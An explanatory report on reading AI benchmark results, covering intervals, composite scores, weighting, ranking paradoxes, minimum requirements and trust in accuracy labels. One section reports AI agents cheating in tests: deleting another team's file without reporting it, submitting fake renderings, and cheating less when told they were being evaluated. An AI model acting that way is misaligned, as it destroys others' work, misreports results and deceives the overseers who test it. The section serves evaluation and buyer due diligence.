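### A one-point lead on a capability index

ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first among 198 models on Epoch AI's capability index, beating OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. Epoch AI later put the scores at 162.5 and 161.7, with 90% intervals of 159.3 to 165.8 and 159.0 to 164.9. The lead is less than one point, while each interval is about six points wide. If the errors in the two scores were independent, there would be only a roughly 61% chance that Fable 5 is the more capable model.

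Epoch AI has since changed its method to estimate such probabilities directly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra is 72% likely to be more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% likely to be more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. In October, Mantell and Stewart had reported that Astra and Opus 5.5 shared the top spot, which still seems a fair description given the 72% estimate.

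Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is only about three points, but it can still be nearly certain, probably because the two scores share much of their error. If Epoch AI overestimates a benchmark's difficulty, it overrates every model that took that benchmark, and much of the error cancels when it compares two of them. Pairing the hospital's documents has the same advantage. Overlapping intervals on a leaderboard therefore don't prove a tie, and a buyer should ask for a direct comparison of the two models.

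An interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its statistical model cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters 99.9% instead. The replacement value affects the ability estimate. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% corresponds to an ability 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to 46 points above. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) discusses this problem. A buyer can avoid it by choosing tests hard enough that no candidate scores 100%.

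Some evaluators report ties explicitly. When Artificial Analysis compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Opus 5, it described the newer model's lead on one benchmark as "within the confidence interval" and called the two "effectively tied" on another.

### Intervals for composite scores

A composite needs an interval of its own. If the hospital measures all four metrics on the same documents, a difficult batch may lower several of them at once, and such shared errors don't cancel in the mean. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, work out how much this matters. For a mean of $n$ metrics that are equally weighted and equally uncertain, with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between their errors,

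$$\frac{\text{correct width}}{\text{width assuming independence}} = \sqrt{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

With four metrics whose errors have an average correlation of 0.3, the correct interval for the mean is 1.38 times as wide as one that assumes independent errors. If each metric is uncertain by 5 points either way, the mean is uncertain by 3.4 points instead of 2.5. If the errors tend to go in opposite directions, the correlation is negative and the correct interval is narrower than the one that assumes independence.

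A leads B by only 2 points on the mean, so the hospital should check that lead directly. It can use a paired bootstrap, as Sokolov and colleagues do. A computer draws 200 documents at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates every metric and both composites. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps between the composites gives a 95% interval for A's lead.

In simulations, Sokolov and colleagues tested intervals meant to contain the true composite 95% of the time. Intervals calculated with the paired method contained it 94% to 97% of the time. Intervals calculated as if the metrics were independent contained it anywhere from 80% to almost 100% of the time.

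Treating scores from the same test data as independent can change a decision. Sokolov and colleagues also tested two credit-risk models on the same 300 loan applicants and multiplied their scores, as one might for two AI agents that work in sequence. The product was 0.827, with an interval of 0.787 to 0.867. Assuming independence narrowed the interval to 0.796 to 0.857. Someone who required the lower bound to be at least 0.79 would pass the pair only if they assumed independence. But for composites of a single model on the same data, the assumption changed the interval's width by at most about 3%, and usually made it too wide.

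A decision that depends on several metrics needs a joint confidence region, the set of combinations of values that fit the results. If four 95% intervals are independent, all four contain their true values only 81% of the time. A joint region is designed to contain all four true values 95% of the time, and it accounts for correlations between the metrics.

When the composite is the minimum, only the lowest metric counts, so the composite normally has the same interval as that metric. But if two metrics are nearly tied for lowest, the usual methods become unreliable, and Sokolov and colleagues advise looking at the intervals for the individual metrics. B's two lowest results, 0.82 and 0.86, could well be that close, since sampling error could account for the gap.

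### Changing the weights

A has the highest mean at equal weights. The hospital can raise the weight on documents free of dangerous errors, share the rest equally among the other three metrics and see when the winner changes. Given A's 16-point deficit to B on dangerous errors and 8-point average lead on the rest, the two tie when

$$16w = 8(1-w), \qquad w = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

B wins at any higher weight if the rest is shared equally. A leads B by 10 points on fluency, 8 on meaning and 6 in the worst-served language. The order would flip at 38% if all the remaining weight went to fluency, and at 27% if it all went to the worst-served language. So B wins above 38% and A wins below 27%, however the hospital divides the rest.

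Sampling error makes the flipping point uncertain too. If the systems were tested on separate sets of 200 documents, A's 16-point deficit would have an interval of about 8 to 24 points, so the flipping point could be anywhere between 25% and 50%. A clinician who gives dangerous errors 60% of the weight can choose B without more testing, but one who gives them 35% has no firm answer yet, because 35% falls within that range.

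Another approach is to try thousands of random weightings. If every division of the weight among the four metrics is equally likely, A beats B in 70% of cases. Many of those weightings give dangerous errors almost no weight, which no clinician would accept, so the result doesn't mean that A has a 70% chance of being the better system. Random weightings show how sensitive a ranking is to the weights, but someone still has to choose them.

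Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, used both approaches on a large scale. They ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 models and averaged the results into nine scores per model, covering areas such as made-up facts, insecure code and refusals of harmless requests. They then re-ranked the 15 models with the highest plain averages under six sets of weights, each meant to suit a different use:

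| Weights suited to | Model in first place | Rank of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No particular use (equal weights) | GPT-5 mini | 7 |
| Healthcare | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 |
| Coding assistant | GPT-5 mini | 14 |
| Customer chatbot | Gemini 3 Flash | 5 |
| Content moderation | GPT-5 mini | 12 |
| Research | GPT-4o | 1 |

GPT-4o moves so far because it has the highest privacy score (91 points) but a poor score (51 points) for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Switching between sets of weights reversed the order of 27% of the pairs among these 15 models on average.

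Deniz and colleagues also drew 10,000 random weightings, which reversed the order of about 11% of model pairs on average compared with equal weights. One of the four models that led under equal weights came first in 82% of the draws, but eight different models came first at least once, and on average only two-thirds of the original top five stayed in the top five. They conclude that the broad tiers are stable but the order within them is not.

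The ranking is stable partly because the 11% covers all the models, including very small ones that do badly at almost everything and that no reasonable weighting would put near the top. A buyer can use the equal-weights ranking to discard weak models, but not to choose among the leaders. Even the healthcare result is doubtful, because Claude Haiku 4.5 leads GPT-5 mini by only 0.4 points and the profile scores come without intervals. The tables also label these two models "Claude-4.5" and "GPT-5", so a buyer who reads only the ranking could order a different model from the one that came first.

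### Changing the competitors

As with the hospital's A and B, a ranking by mean win rate can change when other systems enter. In this invented case, X beats Y on two of three tasks, and then two weaker systems join:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Win rate, X and Y only | Win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Y | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
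| P | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | | 0.44 |
| Q | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 | | 0.11 |

P and Q score below both X and Y on the first two tasks, where X still wins every comparison and Y now wins two out of three. On the third task, P and Q score between Y and X, so Y wins every comparison and X wins none. Y now has the higher average win rate, 0.78 to X's 0.67, even though neither system's scores have changed.

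The new order can be defended, because Y has the higher mean, 0.85 to 0.83, and leads X by 10 points on task 3 while trailing by only 2 on each of the other tasks. But the win rate reflected the size of that lead only because P and Q happened to enter and scored between Y and X on task 3. A buyer should therefore remove each competitor in turn, recalculating the ranking each time, and then compare the top two alone.

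Comparing systems two at a time doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose three tasks rank three systems as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y on two tasks, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so whichever system the buyer picks, another beats it on most tasks.

### What Arrow's theorem covers

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that no voting rule can avoid all such problems. For benchmarks, the tasks are the voters and the systems are the candidates. Suppose there are at least three systems and a finite number of tasks, and a rule has to turn any possible set of task rankings into one consistent overall ranking. Two further conditions seem reasonable:

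- If every task places X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each task orders X and Y, so other systems cannot affect it.

Arrow's theorem shows that a rule can meet all these conditions only if a single task dictates the overall ranking. Whenever one system ranks above another on that task, it also ranks above it overall, regardless of the results on the other tasks. The mean win rate meets the first condition and has no dictating task, so it must violate the second.

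Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only the order of the systems on each task. It stops applying once scores are comparable across tasks, so that a one-point gain on one task can be weighed against a one-point gain on another. A weighted mean then meets both conditions without a dictator, because the order of X and Y depends only on their own scores. But the impossibility returns if each task has its own arbitrary scale, like BLEU and accuracy, and the ranking must not depend on the choice of scale. Someone has to judge how much a point on each task is worth, and the theorem doesn't help with that. It also doesn't show that any particular ranking will flip, only that no rule it covers is safe for every possible set of results.

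Rescaling can bring back the dependence on competitors. Some evaluators give the best system on each task a 1 and the worst a 0. With only X and Y in the table above, X's average after rescaling is 0.67 and Y's is 0.33. Adding P and Q raises Y's average to 0.93 and leaves X's at 0.67. Rescaling against fixed reference points, such as random guessing and professional performance, avoids this.

A model's score on a capability index can also shift slightly when other models' results are added, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. An earlier Epoch AI table has Gemini 3 Pro ahead of GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0, and a later one has GPT-5.2 ahead by 153.3 to 153.1. New results or changes to the method could have caused the reversal. The models' intervals overlap in both tables, so neither order was firm.

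In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt studied existing benchmarks and found that the more the order of models varied across a benchmark's tasks, the more easily irrelevant changes altered the overall ranking. If the order is the same on every task, adding a model cannot change the order of the leaders, but then one task would have been enough. A buyer who wants a benchmark to cover many different abilities should expect a less stable ranking.

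### Reporting the result

A report to the hospital's board could replace "A ranks first" with a table like this:

| Comparison | Result | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors, A and B | B better by 16 points (95% interval 8 to 24) | Firm |
| Dangerous errors, B and C | B better by 1 point (−2 to 4) | Tie |
| Weighted mean, A and B | A ahead by 2 points at equal weights | B leads once dangerous errors carry more than a third of the weight (between 25% and 50%, allowing for sampling error) |
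| Mean win rate, A and B | A ahead by 0.75 to 0.63 | B leads if two more systems like C enter |

B and C form the top tier on dangerous errors, and A is in the tier below. Tiers are easy to read, but their boundaries can be arbitrary because B may tie with C, and C with a fourth system, even though B is clearly better than the fourth. The report should therefore include the paired intervals for any systems the board might buy.

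Sokolov and colleagues propose attaching a certificate to a composite score, like the calibration certificate of a measuring instrument. It would record the model version, the test sample, the individual metrics and their correlations, the interval around the score, and a due date for retesting. In their example, a score of 0.808 has an interval of 0.768 to 0.847. The score passes a threshold of 0.75 because the whole interval is above it, but a threshold of 0.80 falls inside the interval, so a person makes the decision.

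## Deciding when the metrics disagree

The hospital's board still has to choose a translation system, and system A leads on three metrics out of four but is far behind on dangerous errors. The board can work through four steps:

1. Set minimum requirements. A minimum requirement is a level on one metric that a system must reach whatever its other results.
2. Remove every system that fails a minimum requirement.
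3. Remove every dominated system. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one.
4. Weigh the remaining systems by the cost of their errors.

As with the sepsis tools, the board should write down the minimums and the costs before it sees any results.

### Applying the steps to the translation systems

The hospital requires at least 0.80 of documents to be free of clinically important error, and it compares this minimum with the lower end of each system's 95% interval. A real hospital would want a much higher minimum, but 0.80 makes the steps easy to follow.

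| | Documents free of clinically important error | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.70 | 0.64 to 0.76 | Fails |
| System B | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.91 | Passes |
| System C | 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.90 | Passes, but B dominates it |

A is eliminated despite having the highest mean. C barely passes, since one more faulty document among its 200 would have put its lower end at 0.795. The third step then eliminates C because B is better on all four metrics. Only B remains, so no weighing is needed.

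Using the lower end of the interval protects patients from a system that scored well by chance. A system with a true rate of exactly 0.80 would pass this test about 4% of the time. If the hospital looked only at the score, the same system would pass more than half the time. The drawback is that good systems sometimes fail. One with a true rate of 0.86 would fail about 30% of the time with 200 documents, but less than 1% of the time with 800.

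Strict requirements need long tests even if the system makes no mistakes. Lonkar gives the number of error-free cases needed to show, with confidence $1-\alpha$, that the true error rate is at most $\eta$:

$$n \ge \frac{\log \alpha}{\log(1-\eta)}$$

To be 95% confident that at most 5% of documents contain a dangerous error, the hospital would need to check 59 documents and find no dangerous errors. For a limit of one in 1,000, it would need to check about 2,995 and again find none. Both numbers are valid only if the cases are independent.

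The order of the second and third steps matters. Another system could beat C on every metric and score 0.88 on dangerous errors, but still fail because its supplier tested it on only 50 documents and its interval therefore starts at 0.79. If the hospital had already discarded C because this system beat it, the hospital would have lost an acceptable candidate.

Dominance also covers only the metrics in the table. If C cost half as much as B, or could run on the hospital's own computers, B would no longer dominate C.

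A metric should have a minimum score when failure on it would be unacceptable in this use. Lonkar gives the example of a date, which matters moderately in a search index but is critical when it determines a filing deadline. Similarly, a wrong print date on discharge instructions is harmless, but a wrong date for stopping a blood thinner can harm the patient. The board should set few minimums, because each one adds another chance for a good system to fail through bad luck.

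### When no system passes

If the minimum is instead 0.95, all three systems clearly fail, because the highest upper end in the table is B's 0.91. A ranking would still put one of them first, and a committee that had to name a winner would probably buy B and send home 14 dangerous documents in every 100. Because the top-ranked system may still be unfit for use, the committee must be able to reject all the candidates.

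If the minimum were 0.85, the hospital wouldn't know whether B is good enough, because B's score is above 0.85 but its interval starts below it. The hospital could test more documents, though it would need about 4,600 if the score stayed at 0.86.

Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of them met the standard that Epoch AI sets for employees, not even the two at the top of its capability index.

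It is easier to reject every candidate if the board has already decided what to do in that case. The hospital could keep its human translators, or have a translator check B's drafts. Lonkar derives a rule for when such checking is worth its cost. Let $q$ be the probability that the system's output is right, $r$ the probability that an error remains after review, $c$ the cost of a review and $L$ the cost of an error. Review has the lower expected cost when

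$$q < 1 - r - \frac{c}{L}$$

If a review costs $30, an error costs $400 on average, and 3% of documents still contain an error after review, the right-hand side is 0.895. B's 0.86 is below that, so the hospital should check B's documents. Checking lowers the expected cost per document from $56 to $42. About 97% of the checked documents would be free of dangerous errors, so B with a translator might pass the requirement that B alone fails, but the hospital would have to test the combination.

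Lonkar also says that nobody should relax a requirement after seeing the test errors. That is a good default, but a board may have set its minimum without considering what happens if no system passes. If patients currently go home with English instructions they can't read, insisting on 0.95 might leave them worse off than using B. In that case, the board should change the requirement openly, record why, and test the systems again on new documents. It can avoid the problem by measuring its current practice first and using that figure to help set the minimum.

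### Setting weights by exchange

The fourth step matters when several systems pass and none is at least as good as the others on every metric. Suppose system D produces 95 error-free documents in 100, scores 0.78 on fluency, and matches B on keeping the meaning and in the worst-served language. D produces nine fewer dangerous documents per 100 than B, but its fluency is eight points lower.

A board might ask clinicians how important each metric is, and they might answer "40% for safety and 20% for each of the others". These cautious-sounding weights make one dangerous document per 100 equivalent to two points of fluency, so a system that was ten points more fluent could produce five more dangerous documents per 100 and still get the same overall score.

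A better question is "How many points of fluency would you give up to have one fewer document in 100 contain a dangerous error?" If the answer is five, dangerous errors get five times the weight of fluency. Similar questions about the other two metrics give the remaining weights. Anyone who would give up at least 0.9 points should prefer D to B, since D scores eight points lower on fluency but has nine fewer documents in 100 with a dangerous error.

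The question works because it specifies units. A weight of 40% has no fixed meaning until someone defines one point of the metric. If the hospital counted error-free sentences instead of documents, again with 20 sentences per document, one point would correspond to 20 dangerous documents per 100. Under the same weights of 40% and 20%, avoiding one dangerous document would then count as much as a tenth of a point of fluency, a twentieth of the earlier rate.

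Clinicians should judge the trade-off from more than one starting level of fluency. Losing five points may matter little for a very fluent system, but it could make a system's documents useless if patients can already hardly read them. It also helps to ask the reverse question of how many extra dangerous documents clinicians would accept for ten more points of fluency. If the two answers imply different weights, the board can test whether its choice of system changes anywhere between those weights.

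Sometimes a better score on one metric should carry no weight in the decision. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes an airport authority choosing between two equally accurate face-recognition systems. One is faster, and its vendor cites a higher score on a composite called "system operational adequacy" to justify a much higher fee. Passengers have to queue anyway, so the authority concludes that the extra speed is worth nothing to it.

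Voting still involves a choice of weights, because it gives each metric one vote. In *Multi-Criteria Model Comparison for Large Language Models*, Harman and Scheuerman propose that a model should win if it beats each rival on most criteria. If no model does, each gets points for its rank on each criterion. When they applied the points to 67 models on an older Stanford leaderboard, Llama 2 came first for accuracy but seventh overall, partly because it had no scores in three of the eight categories. In the hospital's original table, A would win outright because it beats both B and C on three of the four metrics, even though it has the most dangerous errors. After the minimum requirement removes A, the same method selects B.

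### Expected cost

When the hospital can count the consequences of errors, it can compare expected costs directly. Suppose a dangerous error leads to a $500 clinic visit one time in five and to a $15,000 readmission one time in 50. Its average cost is $100 + $300 = $400. Suppose also that fluency is the share of documents that patients understand without phoning a nurse, and that each call costs $20. D charges $15 more per document than B. In the third option, a translator checks B's documents for $30 each, which leaves three dangerous errors per 100 documents and the same number of calls.

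| Cost per 100 documents if a dangerous error costs | $150 | $400 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | $2,380 | $5,880 | $14,280 |
| D | $2,690 | $3,940 | $6,940 |
| B, checked by a translator | $3,730 | $4,480 | $6,280 |

For D at $400, the total is 5 × $400 for errors, 22 × $20 for calls and 100 × $15 for the higher price. Each option is cheapest in one column. B costs least if an error costs under about $184, D if it costs between $184 and $670, and B with a translator if it costs more than $670. The choice depends on how often a mistranslation leads to readmission. The hospital may be able to estimate that rate from its own records, but no translation benchmark will contain it.

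These are only the hospital's costs. Adding a value for patients' pain or lost income would move the decision to the right in the table. An average can also make many small harms look the same as a few deaths, which is one reason to set minimum requirements before adding up costs.

### Net benefit

Researchers who study clinical prediction models use a related measure, net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006 as part of a method called decision curve analysis. It needs no prices. It counts the cases that a tool catches and subtracts its false alarms at a stated exchange rate:

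$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true alarms}}{N} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{N} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $N$ is the number of patients and $p$ is the lowest risk at which a clinician would want to act. A clinician who would examine a patient only if the risk of sepsis is at least one in 21 accepts 20 false alarms for each real case, so $p/(1-p)$ is 1/20.

The two sepsis tools from earlier make a good example. In 1,000 hospital stays, 70 of them with sepsis, tool A caught 60 cases with 200 false alarms and tool B caught 50 with 60. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 stays, including what the hospital would get by examining everyone or by having no alarms:

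| One missed case is as bad as | Tool A | Tool B | Examine everyone | No alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 false alarms | 20 | 38 | −116 | 0 |
| 20 false alarms | 50 | 47 | 24 | 0 |
| 100 false alarms | 58 | 49 | 61 | 0 |

A net benefit of 50 is as good as catching 50 cases with no false alarms. B is better at the first exchange rate and A at the second. At the third, examining every patient is better than using either tool. B has the higher accuracy in every row. Because net benefit can also be calculated for examining everyone or no one, it shows when no tool is worth using.

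### Whether some qualities can be traded at all

Exchange rates and expected costs assume that enough of one good thing can make up for a lack of another. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) describe three conditions as non-fungible, meaning that a surplus on one cannot compensate for falling below the required level on another. They consider all three necessary before a person is justified in relying on an AI system's output: the system must communicate the limits of its competence, let users inspect and contest what it produces, and not discount the knowledge or experience of particular groups.

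Karnatak and colleagues argue that each condition guards against a different defect. They discuss an audit in which researchers changed only the names on résumés and found that three models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of the racial comparisons. A clearer explanation of the ranking might help a recruiter notice the bias, but it wouldn't remove it. Similarly, letting lawyers inspect an answer doesn't make up for a system that overstates its confidence, because a lawyer who sees no sign of doubt has little reason to inspect it. Karnatak and colleagues compare their view to the capabilities approach in political philosophy, which holds that a good life needs several distinct things and that no average can replace them. They accept composites as rough summaries but want evaluators to test each condition against its own threshold.

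An economist could reply that every choice implies an exchange rate, even if no one states it. A hospital that sets its minimum at 0.80 instead of 0.90 accepts up to ten more dangerous documents per 100 in return for a wider choice of systems. A hard minimum also lets a tiny difference decide the outcome. C passes with 170 error-free documents but would fail with 169, however good it was otherwise, although patients would hardly notice the difference.

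The reply is right that a minimum contains a trade-off, but this doesn't show that the hospital should do without one. Fluency still can't make up for a wrong dose, and a minimum also makes it harder for someone who wants to buy A to find weights that justify it. The reply does show that the level of the minimum needs its own defence. Karnatak and colleagues leave the levels to each context and give no numbers. Their argument concerns three conditions for justified reliance, so it doesn't show that every metric needs a minimum.

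The hospital can keep the minimum score while making small differences around it matter less. It could decide in advance to test more documents whenever a system scores close to the minimum. It should also keep counting dangerous errors for systems above the minimum, as the expected-cost table does, because a system that passes at 0.81 is still much worse for patients than one that passes at 0.95.

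### Finished work against cheating

Two results from late 2026 on leading AI agents seem to conflict in a similar way. Claude Fable 5.2 is well ahead on the Remote Labor Index, but GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less in tests by the security firm Gray Swan.

The Remote Labor Index measures how much paid freelance work an agent can do. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the index consists of 240 real projects in 23 fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects that pass.

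Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

| | Anthropic model | OpenAI model |
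|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, projects accepted | Claude Fable 5.2: 41.3% | GPT-6 Astra: about 21% |
| Gray Swan, runs with cheating | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |

The OpenAI models in the two rows are different versions, so the table doesn't show that Fable 5.2 completes more projects than GPT-6.2 Astra. The figures in the first row come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, and Gray Swan's report on GPT-6.2 Astra is dated 17 November. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design. But they found it weak at software engineering, and they called Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive".

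A buyer should ask how much each agent could spend. In the index's July results, Claude Fable 5 had a limit of $150 per project and the other new models had $50, as 新智元 notes, partly because Fable's tokens cost more. The buyer should also check who graded the November projects, since AI judges had overstated GPT-5.5's result almost threefold in July.

The cheating rates are uncertain too. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Faisal gives its interval as 1.2% to 7.8%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative post on the forum LessWrong, reports a larger difference between these two Anthropic models on another test, where Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. The post also reports that Fable 5.2's cheating in one environment fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt included a sentence describing the environment as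 a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.2 can sometimes tell that it is being tested, it may cheat more in real work than its test scores suggest.

OpenAI's models do not always cheat less than other companies' models. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, three older OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, compared with 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A buyer needs a cheating rate for the version on offer, measured on tasks like the ones the model will do.

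Suppose further tests showed that GPT-6.2 Astra also completes 21% of projects, and that all these rates held for a firm's own work. For every 100 jobs, Fable 5.2 would finish about 20 more than Astra and cheat on about three more. It would be the better choice if the harm from one case of cheating were smaller than the benefit of six finished jobs. A design studio might accept that rate of cheating if its staff inspect everything before a client sees it. The inspection would have to be thorough, because GPT-5.5 once submitted fake renderings for a 3D modelling project that reviewers could detect only by opening the model file.

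When a firm lets agents manage shared servers overnight, nobody is there to notice if an agent wrongly deletes a file. The firm should therefore set a maximum cheating rate before it compares the models on finished work, and should require the upper end of the interval around a model's measured cheating rate to fall within that limit. If Fable 5.2's interval is about as wide as Opus 5.5's, there is not yet enough evidence that Fable 5.2 would meet a limit of 5%.

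## What scores do to people's trust and reliance

Once the hospital has chosen a translation system, its doctors may hear how well the system scored, and the software may show a quality label beside each translation. To find out how such scores affect people's reliance on AI outputs, researchers usually show different groups the same outputs with different scores. If one group accepts more of the outputs, the score is the likely reason.

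### Telling people how accurate a system is

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 online workers to predict the outcome of 40 real speed dates. For each date, workers read about the two people, including how one had rated the other, and guessed whether the rater wanted a second date. They then saw a model's prediction and could switch to it. Some workers knew nothing about the model's accuracy. Others read that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large data set. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies and picked dates on which all four made the same predictions.

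Workers who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the other workers did. One measure was how often workers who first disagreed with the model switched to its answer. Switching measures reliance better than agreement does, because agreement also includes workers who would have given the same answer anyway. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switching, so most of the variation had other causes.

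Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, gave the same task to 1,224 workers. For about half of them, the model got only 55% of the first 20 dates right. Before these workers learned this, those who had read that the model's accuracy was 90% switched to its answer 5.5 percentage points more often than those who had read that it was 60%.

People may respond to the presence of an accuracy figure as much as to its size. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants tried to tell genuine reviews from deceptive ones, with help from a model that was right 87% of the time. They got 51% right alone, 62% when they saw the model's predictions, and 75% when they also read that its accuracy was 87%. Other groups saw the same predictions but read that the accuracy was 70%, 60% or 50%. People who read "50%" followed the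 model more often than people who saw no figure, even though 50% accuracy on a two-way question is no better than guessing. The effect largely disappeared when people also read that the model was correct "5 out of 10 times".

A hospital might therefore increase reliance just by printing "accuracy: 86%" on its staff website. However, in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), an accuracy statement did not significantly increase people's trust in a model's predictions, though a modest effect could have gone undetected.

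*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) tested how true and false accuracy figures affect people who use an AI's advice to spot computer-generated faces. People agreed more often with a 60% accurate AI when told it was 90% accurate, and less often with a 90% accurate AI when told it was 60% accurate. Even with these false figures, they agreed more often with the more accurate AI. The paper explains this by people's ability to recognise good advice for themselves, but some of the difference would appear even if they never saw the advice. Suppose a person judges 60% of faces correctly and makes errors unrelated to the AI's. Without seeing any advice, this person will agree with the 90% accurate AI on 58% of faces and with the 60% accurate AI on 52%.

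In both the face and the review experiments, people followed a good model too little. Participants who knew that the AI was right about 90% of faces were right about only 65%, and would have done much better by accepting all of its answers. In tasks like these, anything that makes people follow the model more will make them more accurate, including a false accuracy score. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a score helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

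### After people have seen the system work

Halfway through the speed-dating experiment, each worker learned how many of the first 20 dates they and the model had predicted correctly. The model always had 16 right, or 80%. On the next 20 dates, the stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation in switching, down from 6.1% on the first 20.

In a second experiment with 757 people, Yin and colleagues varied how many of the first 20 dates the model got right. When it got all 20 right, people still followed it more if its stated accuracy was 90% than if it was 60%, but when it got only 11 right, the stated accuracy no longer made a detectable difference. A third experiment compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, and with this wider gap the stated accuracy made a difference even after a poor result.

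In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, the accuracy people observed affected them more than the accuracy they had read about. Learning that the model had got 19 of 20 dates right instead of 11 increased later switching by 0.75 standard deviations, while a stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% increased it by only 0.19.

If the people in a large test resemble the people a user applies the model to, 20 new cases should barely change the user's estimate of its accuracy. The 90% figure in the first experiment came from a test on 500 people. Someone who added the 16 correct predictions out of 20 to those 450 out of 500 would still put the model's accuracy at about 90%, and someone who had read 60% would put it at about 61%. By that reasoning, people gave the stated accuracy too little weight. But at a hospital using Epic's sepsis model, the patients may have differed from those in the vendor's test,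 and the staff's own experience could well have been a better guide than the vendor's figure.

Early experience with a tool also depends partly on luck. If many wards start using a tool that is right 90% of the time, about 39% of them will see it get at least 19 of its first 20 cases right, and about 13% will see it get 16 or fewer right. Staff in these two groups of wards could end up relying on the same tool to very different degrees.

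An exploratory analysis by Yin and colleagues suggests that workers trusted the model more if it had done better than they had, unless its accuracy had fallen far below the stated figure. This is a sensible rule, but few doctors have an accuracy figure for their own decisions to compare with the model's.

### Choosing between systems

Unlike the workers in these experiments, who had to use the model they were given, a buyer can choose between models. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kennedy and colleagues showed people randomly generated pairs of models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend, and asked which they preferred. People paid most attention to the size of the training data, the source of the algorithm and the stated accuracy, and less often considered how relevant the training data were. A hospital that chose a sepsis model this way could easily end up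 with one whose high accuracy was measured on patients unlike its own.

Buyers may also want more than an accuracy figure. In another study that Yin and colleagues cite, Kay and colleagues asked people whether four imagined tools performed acceptably. People tended to give more weight to recall than to precision, so missed cases bothered them more than false alarms, though the size of the difference depended on the tool.

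The experiments on stated accuracy gave people a percentage, not a leaderboard rank. They can't show whether "first of 74 models" would influence a buyer more than "65 points", or whether buyers would ignore a one-point lead once they learned that the two models' confidence intervals overlap.

### A confidence label beside each answer

An output-level score can do something that a stated accuracy can't, which is to tell people *which* answers to accept. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone. They then saw an AI's answer, with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their minds. The AI was really a script that gave the right answer to exactly ten puzzles. Its confidence was scripted too:

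| | AI's answer right | AI's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | Calibrated | Miscalibrated |
| **Low confidence** | Miscalibrated | Calibrated |

Eight puzzles were calibrated in this sense, seven were miscalibrated, and the other five had medium confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles (95% interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4).

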